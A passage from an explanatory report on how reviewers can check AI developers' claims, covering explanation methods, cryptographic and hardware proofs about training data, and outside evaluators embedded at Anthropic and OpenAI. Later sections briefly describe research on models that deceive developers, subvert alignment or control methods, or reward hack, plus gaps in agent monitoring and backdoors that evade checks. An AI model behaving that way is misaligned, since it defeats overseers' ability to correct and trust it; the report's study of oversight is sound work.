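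To see how many pairs are needed to expose the model, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and swapped applicants' protected details. Changing employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status together altered 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. If each pair has a chance *p* of exposing the model, the probability that *n* independent pairs all fail to expose it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Getting this probability below 1% takes about 107 pairs when *p* is 4.25% and 1,700 when *p* is 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555.

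They regard this as a serious obstacle. It is one for a rejected applicant, but it is a small job for an auditor with automated access, unless the provider limits the number of queries. The argument therefore counts heavily against laws that rely on giving each person an explanation, but much less against giving a reviewer the right to query the model. Paired tests can also miss discrimination, because a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race will treat both members of a pair alike.

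### Explanations between opponents

A developer may also mislead without lying. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may sue, the setting is adversarial. The bank wants an explanation that the customer can't contest, and it usually has many explanations to choose from.

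A complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person and got markedly different rankings of the factors behind it. For the German loan data, they found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. In another test, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. A bank could pick whichever method, settings or model gave the most convenient explanation, and each choice might be defensible on its own.

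Bordt and colleagues conclude that reviewers who can query a model directly should ignore the developer's explanations and test the model themselves. This is good advice for explanations of individual decisions, which they studied, because there may be no single correct explanation of why a model refused someone a loan. It is less convincing for explanations of how a developer chose its data, because questions such as whether the developer deleted one hospital's records have a definite answer that is hard to find by querying the model.

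### What each kind of access lets a reviewer test

How much a reviewer needs the developer's explanation depends on what else the reviewer can examine:

| Access | What the reviewer can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the model treats cases of the reviewer's choice, including matched pairs | Which data the model learned from, and what the developer intended |
| Code and model internals | Whether the explanation software follows accepted practice | Whether another defensible choice would have given a different explanation |
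| Training data | Whom the records cover, and whether they fit the stated selection rules | Records that the developer removed before handing the data over |
| Records and staff | When the developer made each choice, why, and what it rejected | Whatever staff did not write down, do not know or conceal |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends that every audit include, at minimum, the right to query the model, partly because the responses definitely come from the system under review. It acknowledges that such access can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. Bordt and colleagues warn that even complete access may not be enough in practice, because few reviewers have the staff to examine what a large team has built.

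Reviewers can also lose access to a model when its developer retires it. Ku and Siddiqui report that 22 models from three companies were retired a median of about 16 months after release. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified documents for ten years, and generally to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but neither rule requires them to keep the model available. A reviewer who starts work in the third year after release may therefore have only the developer's account of how the model behaved.

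The replacement model does not reliably show what the original would have decided. When Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with a successor recommended by the company that hosted it, the decision changed in 19 of 50 cases. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the changes. Financial auditors have a similar problem with electronic records, and the UK standard suggests that they ask the company early to retain what they will need.

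### What explanations are good for

Reviewers still have reason to ask questions. Auditors use inquiry throughout an audit, and the rule only prevents them from relying on it alone. The UK standard notes that answers may give the auditor new information or contradict other evidence.

Honest developers know things that an outsider is unlikely to guess. A reviewer with 40,000 patient records and hundreds of columns could search for weeks without learning that one hospital recorded a test only when the result was abnormal. An engineer who knows this can mention it in a minute, and the reviewer then knows which records to examine. Without that help, a reviewer may also mistake a harmless oddity for manipulation.

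An explanation is also useful because it commits the developer to one account. Until then, the developer can adapt its account to whatever the reviewer finds. Afterwards, a finding that contradicts the explanation is evidence that the developer was wrong, although it may have been honestly mistaken, as the builders of the chatbot Lita were about its memory. The six legal reviewers who scored EU AI Act documents had nothing outside the text to check it against. Readers of AI companies' reports on their own models' risks often have nothing either.

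A useful explanation is specific enough to be checked and found wrong. "We deleted every record without a blood count, and no others" fits only one set of deletions, while "We cleaned the data to improve quality" fits almost any.

### Turning an explanation into a test

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and a developer uses a year of its records to train and test a sepsis model. A reviewer finds only 9,000 patients in the dataset instead of 12,000. The developer explains that the hospital's blood analyser was out of order from March to May, and that its software drops every record without a blood count. But the developer may instead have dropped patients whom an earlier version of the model had misclassified, to make the new version look more accurate.

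The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| | If the analyser explains the gap | If the developer dropped difficult cases | Where the reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the missing patients arrived | March to May | Throughout the year | The hospital's admissions list |
| Whether they had a blood count | Almost none did | Most did | The laboratory's own system |
| Share who had sepsis | Similar to other patients | Probably higher | The hospital's diagnosis records |

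None of the places in the last column belongs to the developer. The reviewer should also identify the missing patients by comparing the admissions list with the dataset, because a list from the developer might leave some out.

Then, before looking anything up, the reviewer writes down what result would refute the explanation. The proposed international standards would require something similar when auditors compare a company's figures with what they expected. According to the AUASB, the expectation must be precise enough to detect a misstatement, and the auditor must set a threshold for acceptable differences.

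Here the reviewer might draw 300 of the 3,000 missing patients at random and look for their blood counts. A few could turn up through clerical errors, so the reviewer allows for a rate of 1%, or about three patients. The reviewer rejects the explanation if eight or more patients had a blood count. If the true rate is 1%, the reviewer wrongly rejects the explanation about 1% of the time. If the developer removed 5% of the missing patients for some other reason, the reviewer wrongly accepts it less than 2% of the time. A second reviewer who draws a different sample will almost always reach the same verdict.

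If a developer had slipped in only 20 or 30 awkward cases, the sample would probably miss them. If the laboratory's system is easy to search, the reviewer should check all 3,000 patients instead.

The sepsis comparison is less decisive, because infections vary with the season. The reviewer could compare the missing patients with those admitted in the same months of the previous year. If a much higher share of the missing patients had sepsis, the reviewer would have reason to ask more questions, even if the blood counts fitted the developer's account.

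If the explanation passes, the reviewer has good evidence that the developer did not pick the missing patients by hand. But the dataset still contains almost nobody admitted in spring, so it isn't representative of the hospital's patients even if the explanation is honest. Passing also doesn't prove that the model was trained on this dataset.

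## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about training data

Even a reviewer who has examined every record in a dataset has only the developer's word that the model was trained on it. Many reviewers never see the full dataset, because developers treat training data as trade secrets and hospitals can't freely share patients' records. Cryptography and specialised hardware can address both problems by letting a developer prove a fact about a dataset or a training run to people who see neither the data nor the model. Such proofs are practical for small models but still require a great deal of computation for large ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

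### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

A *commitment* fixes data without revealing them. The developer passes a file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file would give a completely different fingerprint, so the developer can't alter the data later without being detected. If a record contained only a patient's age and sex, anyone could work out the fingerprints of all the possible combinations and look for a match, so the developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing it.

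For large datasets, developers combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A tree for 40,000 records has 16 levels, so the developer can later show that a given record belongs to the set by revealing that record and 16 fingerprints.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes three guarantees: an honest developer's proof always passes, a developer whose data don't fit the statement can't produce one that passes, and the reviewer learns only that suitable data exist.

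The method turns a calculation into polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5). A mistake in the calculation produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the reviewer picks a point at random from *N* possibilities, a false calculation therefore passes with a probability of at most *d* / *N*. In *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *N* is about 2²⁵⁴, so even if *d* were a million, the probability would be less than one in 10⁷⁰.

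A *secure enclave* is a part of a processor that runs a program while preventing the machine's owner from reading or changing the program's memory. The chip then signs a statement of which program ran and what it produced, using a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for. The signed statement is one kind of *attestation*, a signed record that ties a claim to a specific file, model or computation.

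### Proving that no group falls below 10%

Suppose a developer claims that no ethnic group makes up less than 10% of the 40,000 patient records behind a model. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a protocol called ZKAudit that could check this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each record.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the model will see the records.
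3. The developer trains the model. For each batch of records, it produces a proof that it updated the weights (the numbers a model learns) correctly. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a program that counts the records in each group and answers "yes" if the smallest group has at least 4,000.
5. The developer runs the program on the committed records and publishes the answer with a proof.
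6. Anyone can check the proofs, at about 10 milliseconds each.

The proof of the count could use simple equations. For each patient and each group, let *b* be 1 if the ethnicity field in the committed record names that group and 0 if it doesn't. The equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 rules out any other value, and a second equation makes each patient's values add up to 1, so nobody counts twice. The sum of *b* over all records is the group's size, *c*. The number *c* − 4,000 must then appear in a table of the whole numbers from 0 to 36,000. A group of 3,999 gives −1, which isn't in the table, so the developer can't complete the proof. The auditor learns that every group is large enough but not how large any of them is.

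The proofs of training connect this count to the model. Without them, a developer could commit to a balanced dataset and train on a different one.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of a demographic count at $108 for 1,020 images, or about 10 cents per image. The images showed flowers, so the trial measured only the cost of such an audit. It cost at least $282 to prove the training while keeping the model within 1% of its normal accuracy. The image classifier, MobileNet v2, is tiny by current standards, yet proving one update on one image took up to 328 seconds. At that rate, proving a single pass through the 1,020 images would take almost four days on one machine.

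If the auditor is allowed to read some of the records, the proof of the count is unnecessary. After the developer has committed to the data, the auditor picks 1,000 of the 40,000 records at random and the developer reveals them. The auditor rejects the claim if a group has fewer than 76 records in the sample. If the group makes up 10% of the data, this rule wrongly rejects the claim less than 1% of the time, and a group that makes up 5% will almost never pass. But the sample can't reliably distinguish 9.5% from 10%, and it exposes 1,000 patients' records to the auditor.

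### The largest models so far

Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as MobileNet. Liao and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters by proving only *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach and ties the proofs to rules about the data, such as quotas, which could include a 10% minimum. A laptop can check its combined proof for 10,000 updates in 132 milliseconds.

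*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer prove how well a finished model predicts some test text, instead of proving the training itself. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, because a developer who knew the text beforehand could train the model on it. The amount of computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't show which data the developer used.

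The largest model in any of these systems has 31 billion parameters. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, examines figures from Attestable, a start-up that proves that an answer came from a particular model. As of 12 August 2026, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could use to repeat its measurements.

| System | What a valid proof establishes | Largest model | Reported speed of proving |
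|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The model learned from the committed data, and the answer to a question about those data is correct | 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per image |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning update on one example is correct | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning updates are correct and follow stated rules about data | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update |
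| Liang and colleagues | A committed model gets a stated score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |
| Attestable | An answer came from a committed model | 31 billion | 53 tokens (word fragments) per second |

The speeds come from different hardware and settings, so they don't show which method is fastest. Liang and colleagues also timed the operations separately and added up the results. But the table does show that the field is far from proving a whole training run. At 249 seconds per example, proving training on 10,000 examples would take one processor 29 days, plus time for the commitments.

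Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran several of these systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. With long inputs, proving one fine-tuning update of a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds, and checking the proof took 47 seconds. Even with the shortest inputs, checking took nearly 13 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported less than four. Different software versions or ways of measuring may explain the gap. Wang co-wrote both papers, so the test was not fully independent.

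Some systems save time by proving less about training. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has approved and signed, but does not prove every training step. A reviewer would need to ask what prevents the developer from presenting the approved dataset with a model trained on other data.

Cryptographic proofs can also fail to keep everything secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture.

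### A proposal for the most advanced models

Nobody can yet prove how a developer trained one of the most advanced models from scratch. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an earlier estimate that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. At that rate, proving how a $100 million training run was done would cost about $50 trillion.

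In June 2026 they proposed a design that needs fewer resources. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while the auditor's device takes fingerprints of the traffic between the developer's machines. The auditor later picks some training steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that the results match both sets of fingerprints. Without the device, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never happened.

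Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design, which nobody has built, would make training 2% to 10% more expensive, not counting the proofs themselves. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, both of which are increasingly important for the best models.

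Random checks are also much more likely to catch widespread cheating than to catch a single hidden batch of data. If a developer departed from the declared procedure in 1% of steps, 459 random checks would miss this only 1% of the time. If the developer did so in only one step in a million, the same number of checks would find that step in only about one audit in 2,200.

### Enclaves and trust in chip makers

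An enclave runs the training program directly, which is much faster than proving each calculation. For the 10% claim, the developer would load the patient records, the training program and the auditor's counting program into the enclave. The chip would sign a record containing the fingerprints of all three and of the resulting weights, along with the answer "yes". The auditor could then check the signature and confirm that the enclave used the right counting program.

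Laminator, which Duddu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses enclaves to produce attestations about training data, training and a model's outputs. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, uses enclaves for safety tests, without revealing the developer's model or the auditor's test questions to the other party. Users can then verify that they are using a compliant model.

An enclave can check a training job by rerunning only part of it. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats a random sample of the work in an enclave. The system made training take 11% to 36% longer for the models tested. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples.

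The weakness of this approach is that the reviewer has to trust the chip and its maker. Noze notes that NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 processor excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters more in an audit than for an ordinary cloud customer, because the developer under review may own the machine and be able to open it. Putting the machine in someone else's data centre would reduce that risk, but it would not help a government that distrusts the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements because only a handful of companies make such chips.

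*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the reviewer wants to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves when the reviewer is willing to trust the hardware. The choice is mostly theoretical for the largest models, because proofs of their training are not yet available.

### Signed records

A developer can also simply sign a description of how it made a model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose what such a record should contain:

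- the datasets, with their versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and configuration
- the software environment and type of processor
- settings such as the learning rate and batch size
- the start and end times, with fingerprints of the training log and the finished model.

The signature covers the fingerprint of the model file. A customer who downloads the model can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the signed one. If someone has replaced the model or edited the record, the check fails. Tan and colleagues suggest that companies run this check automatically before they use a model, and block or quarantine models whose records are missing or invalid. They have not yet published any results. They acknowledge that the checks may miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

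Signing a record takes almost no computation compared with proving a training run, but the result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the smallest group makes up 5% of the data and the developer signs a record that lists it as 12%. The signature will pass every check, because it shows only that the developer made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. A zero-knowledge proof of the 12% figure would fail if the developer had committed to the real data. The signed record is still useful to an investigator who later gets access to the data, since the developer can't deny having made the claim.

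### What a valid proof can miss

A proof applies only to the data that the developer committed to. Suppose one group accounts for 2,000 of a developer's 40,000 records. The developer could raise its share to 10% before making the commitment:

| Change to the data | Records in the group | All records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
| Relabel 2,000 other patients as members | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
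| Add 2,223 copies of the group's records | 4,223 | 42,223 | 10% |
| Delete 20,000 other patients | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% |

A proof of the 10% minimum would pass after any of the three changes. The auditor could catch exact copies by having the program count different patients instead of records, but slightly altered copies would be harder to find. The program can't detect false labels because it has nothing to check them against. Deleting patients, like deleting SafeRoute's city-centre reports, meets the rule without adding anyone to the small group. Guidehouse's recalculation of Meta's figures had the same weakness, since recalculating figures doesn't show whether the inputs are true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that ZKAudit doesn't protect against data manipulation.

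Training data would be easier to verify if its original source signed it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies calculations whose correctness depends on something outside the computer, such as human judgement or a physical experiment. It proves that no method can provide zero-knowledge proofs for all such calculations, but that a method exists if the outside source signs each of its answers. A hospital could sign every patient's record when it creates it, and the developer could then prove that all the committed records have valid signatures. This would stop the developer from inventing or relabelling patients. The hospital would also have to sign a complete list of patients to stop the developer from leaving any out. Signatures would not reveal a wrong diagnosis, because the hospital would sign whatever the doctor had recorded.

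Proofs of fine-tuning are also limited because they cover only the examples used to train the add-on, not the far larger body of text used to train the original model. A company could prove that every group makes up at least 10% of its fine-tuning data even if the original model's training data contained almost nothing about one of them.

The software that creates and checks the proofs can also be faulty. Xia and colleagues found that in their modified version of one system, zkLLM, a proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights, because the code didn't connect the weights to the statement it was proving. They also cite research showing that a provider can choose a large model's weights so that it does only the work of a much smaller one. The proof that the large model produced an answer would still be valid, but customers would not get what they thought they had paid for.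 A reviewer therefore has to check what a proof covers as well as whether it passes.

The right minimum depends on which patients the model will serve and for what purpose, so even a perfect proof can't show whether 10% is right.

### Testing a finished model for particular data

Without the developer's help, outsiders can test whether a model was trained on a particular text. The usual test measures the model's *loss* on the text, which is low if the model assigned a high probability to each successive word. Since models predict text better after training on it, a very low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

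Such tests often give weak evidence because some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model may assign high probabilities to a standard software licence without having seen that particular copy. A newspaper article may have a low loss because other websites quoted it. Developers also tend to train large models on most passages only once or a few times, which may leave little trace of any one passage.

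Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts that were in the training data and 5% of those that weren't. A publisher applies it to 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100:

| | Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 100 | 20 |
| Not in the training data | 900 | 45 |

Only 20 of the 65 flagged articles, or 31%, were in the training data. The test also missed 80 articles that were in the data, so a negative result is poor evidence that the developer didn't use a text.

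Testing many articles together can give stronger evidence. If the developer had used none of the 1,000 articles, the publisher would expect about 50 flags, and if it had used all of them, about 200. But this works only if the 5% false alarm rate is correct for these articles. To measure that rate, the publisher needs similar texts that were definitely not in the training data. Articles published after training ended meet that requirement, but they cover newer events and may be harder to predict for that reason alone, so the test might only be separating old articles from new ones.

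A publisher can avoid this problem by writing 100 similar random sentences before publication, choosing one at random to include in its articles, and keeping the other 99 secret. If a model has not learned from the articles, the published sentence has a 1% chance of having the lowest loss of the 100. The test may still miss a developer who used the articles, especially if the sentence appeared only once or the developer's software filtered it out.

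The publisher also needs to know the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. Liang and colleagues developed a method that would let a company prove the model's loss on a text of the publisher's choice while keeping the model secret. The publisher could then trust the figure, but a low loss would still have the same innocent explanations.

Reviewers can test claims about training data much better with copies of the model saved during training than with the finished model alone. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use the fact that models temporarily fit the data they have just seen unusually well. If the developer says that a batch of records came just before a saved copy, that copy should predict those records better than earlier or later copies do. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers used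 in training, so that it can't choose them to fit its claims. The reviewer needs both the training data and the saved copies to run this test.

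## Outside reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Cryptography can't yet show how a developer trained one of the most advanced AI models, so reviewers have to examine the company's records and question its staff. This was still unusual in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. By the end of the year, Anthropic had given reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees, and OpenAI had agreed terms with four outside organisations.

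### How Anthropic's terms changed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose. Part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" (misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). This resembles the structure of claims, arguments and evidence that Brundage and others recommended in 2020. But much of the evidence is confidential, so the public can't test the claims.

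METR reviewed the misalignment section under an older agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers of a published review can't tell whether the company has blocked others.

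Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October 2026. Anthropic supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also gave up its veto over their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

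Anthropic said that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. It addresses this by letting evaluators see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as Anthropic allows.

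### OpenAI's four assessors

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Two months later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

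Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task). Its terms differ from both of METR's agreements with Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic, older terms | METR at Anthropic, new terms | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal risk report | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
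| Payment | None | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing, devices and workspace |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | Only of results about internal-only models |
| What can the company redact? | Any part | Any non-public information | It can request redaction of non-public information |
| What can the reviewer disclose about the limits? | That Anthropic made no redactions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

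The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Suppose OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but badly on a more capable one that only its staff use. Transluce could publish the first finding but not the second. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would still learn of the problem.

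That committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's managers. It oversees the company independently of management but is still part of the OpenAI organisation. In the Meta settlement, by contrast, a court could decide what information the reviewer needed. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

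Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Financial auditors also can't rely on staff's answers alone, so this rule might make the report more reliable. But it also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient answer out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence for it, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

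One of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single case would refute this claim, but no sample of records can prove it. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, find no attempts, and would have recognised any that were there, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains an attempt. If they would have recognised only half of all attempts, the limit rises to two in 1,000. Across millions of sessions, either limit would still allow thousands of attempts.

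METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, may well improve safety, but its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. It will publish some of its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

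Outside testers had already found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. The company has since changed what that monitoring covers.

Many safety researchers think the new programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That criticism is fair given Altman's pledge, but the programme is still a clear improvement on having no reviewers inside the company. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

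### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its first large assessment under the new arrangement, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October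 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A growth rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old speed. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

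The table also shows how easily a second reviewer could disagree with the first. Someone who repeated METR's main analysis on the same scores should get 1.9, but someone who made different, defensible choices might get 1.1 and conclude that progress had barely accelerated. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't establish that models are improving twice as fast at work with vague goals.

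METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the rate would have reached 1.2 without AI. AI would then have multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, so the rate of progress can double without AI alone having doubled it. A company that sets itself a limit on acceleration needs to specify whether it will measure the total speedup or the speedup caused by AI.

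### What the August report left out

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's claims on this subject in May, when it judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

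Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also read the private version, which was much less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

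Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. The omission could mislead anyone who used the statement to judge whether the company had reached a limit. A sensible rule would let a company claim to be below two only if the whole range of plausible values is below two. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would support neither that claim nor the claim that the figure is above two.

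METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

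### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

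Anthropic redacted nothing under the older terms, but reviewers who have seen only a risk report have few secrets to reveal. The new arrangement let METR see far more, much of it sensitive, so the older terms weren't necessarily better.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because the best evidence of how AI speeds up research is likely to include the methods that make it work, which competitors would want to copy. If publishing them made other companies faster, the audit would add to the risk it was meant to assess. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. It counts in Anthropic's favour that METR was able to publish conclusions that contradicted the impression left by the August report.

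Readers also can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Suppose a company's records showed that each researcher was running twice as many experiments as a year earlier. AI might have made the researchers more productive, or they might have switched to smaller experiments. A reader with the records could check the experiments' size, but one who sees only the reviewer's conclusion has to trust it.

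*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is one of the assessment's most important conclusions, and how much weight it deserves depends on where METR looked and how easily it would have noticed a bottleneck.

Readers therefore still have to rely on someone's word, but they now have METR's as well as Anthropic's. METR has good financial safeguards. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of the companies' model output for free. It is less independent in how it is selected and given access, because Anthropic chose it and could presumably decline to invite it back. A second organisation with the same access could test whether METR's conclusions are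 reproducible while keeping the evidence confidential.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way to tell readers how much an audit can establish. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from audits that rely heavily on the company's statements to ones that could detect deliberate deception:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still takes on trust |
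|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a system, read some internal documents and interview key staff | Written statements about the company and its training methods |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | See samples of training data and logs, repeat some internal tests, and interview staff across the company | That the company is not deliberately falsifying what it provides |
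| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine the internals of all models and investigate any area of concern | That no exceptionally well-hidden deception has escaped notice |
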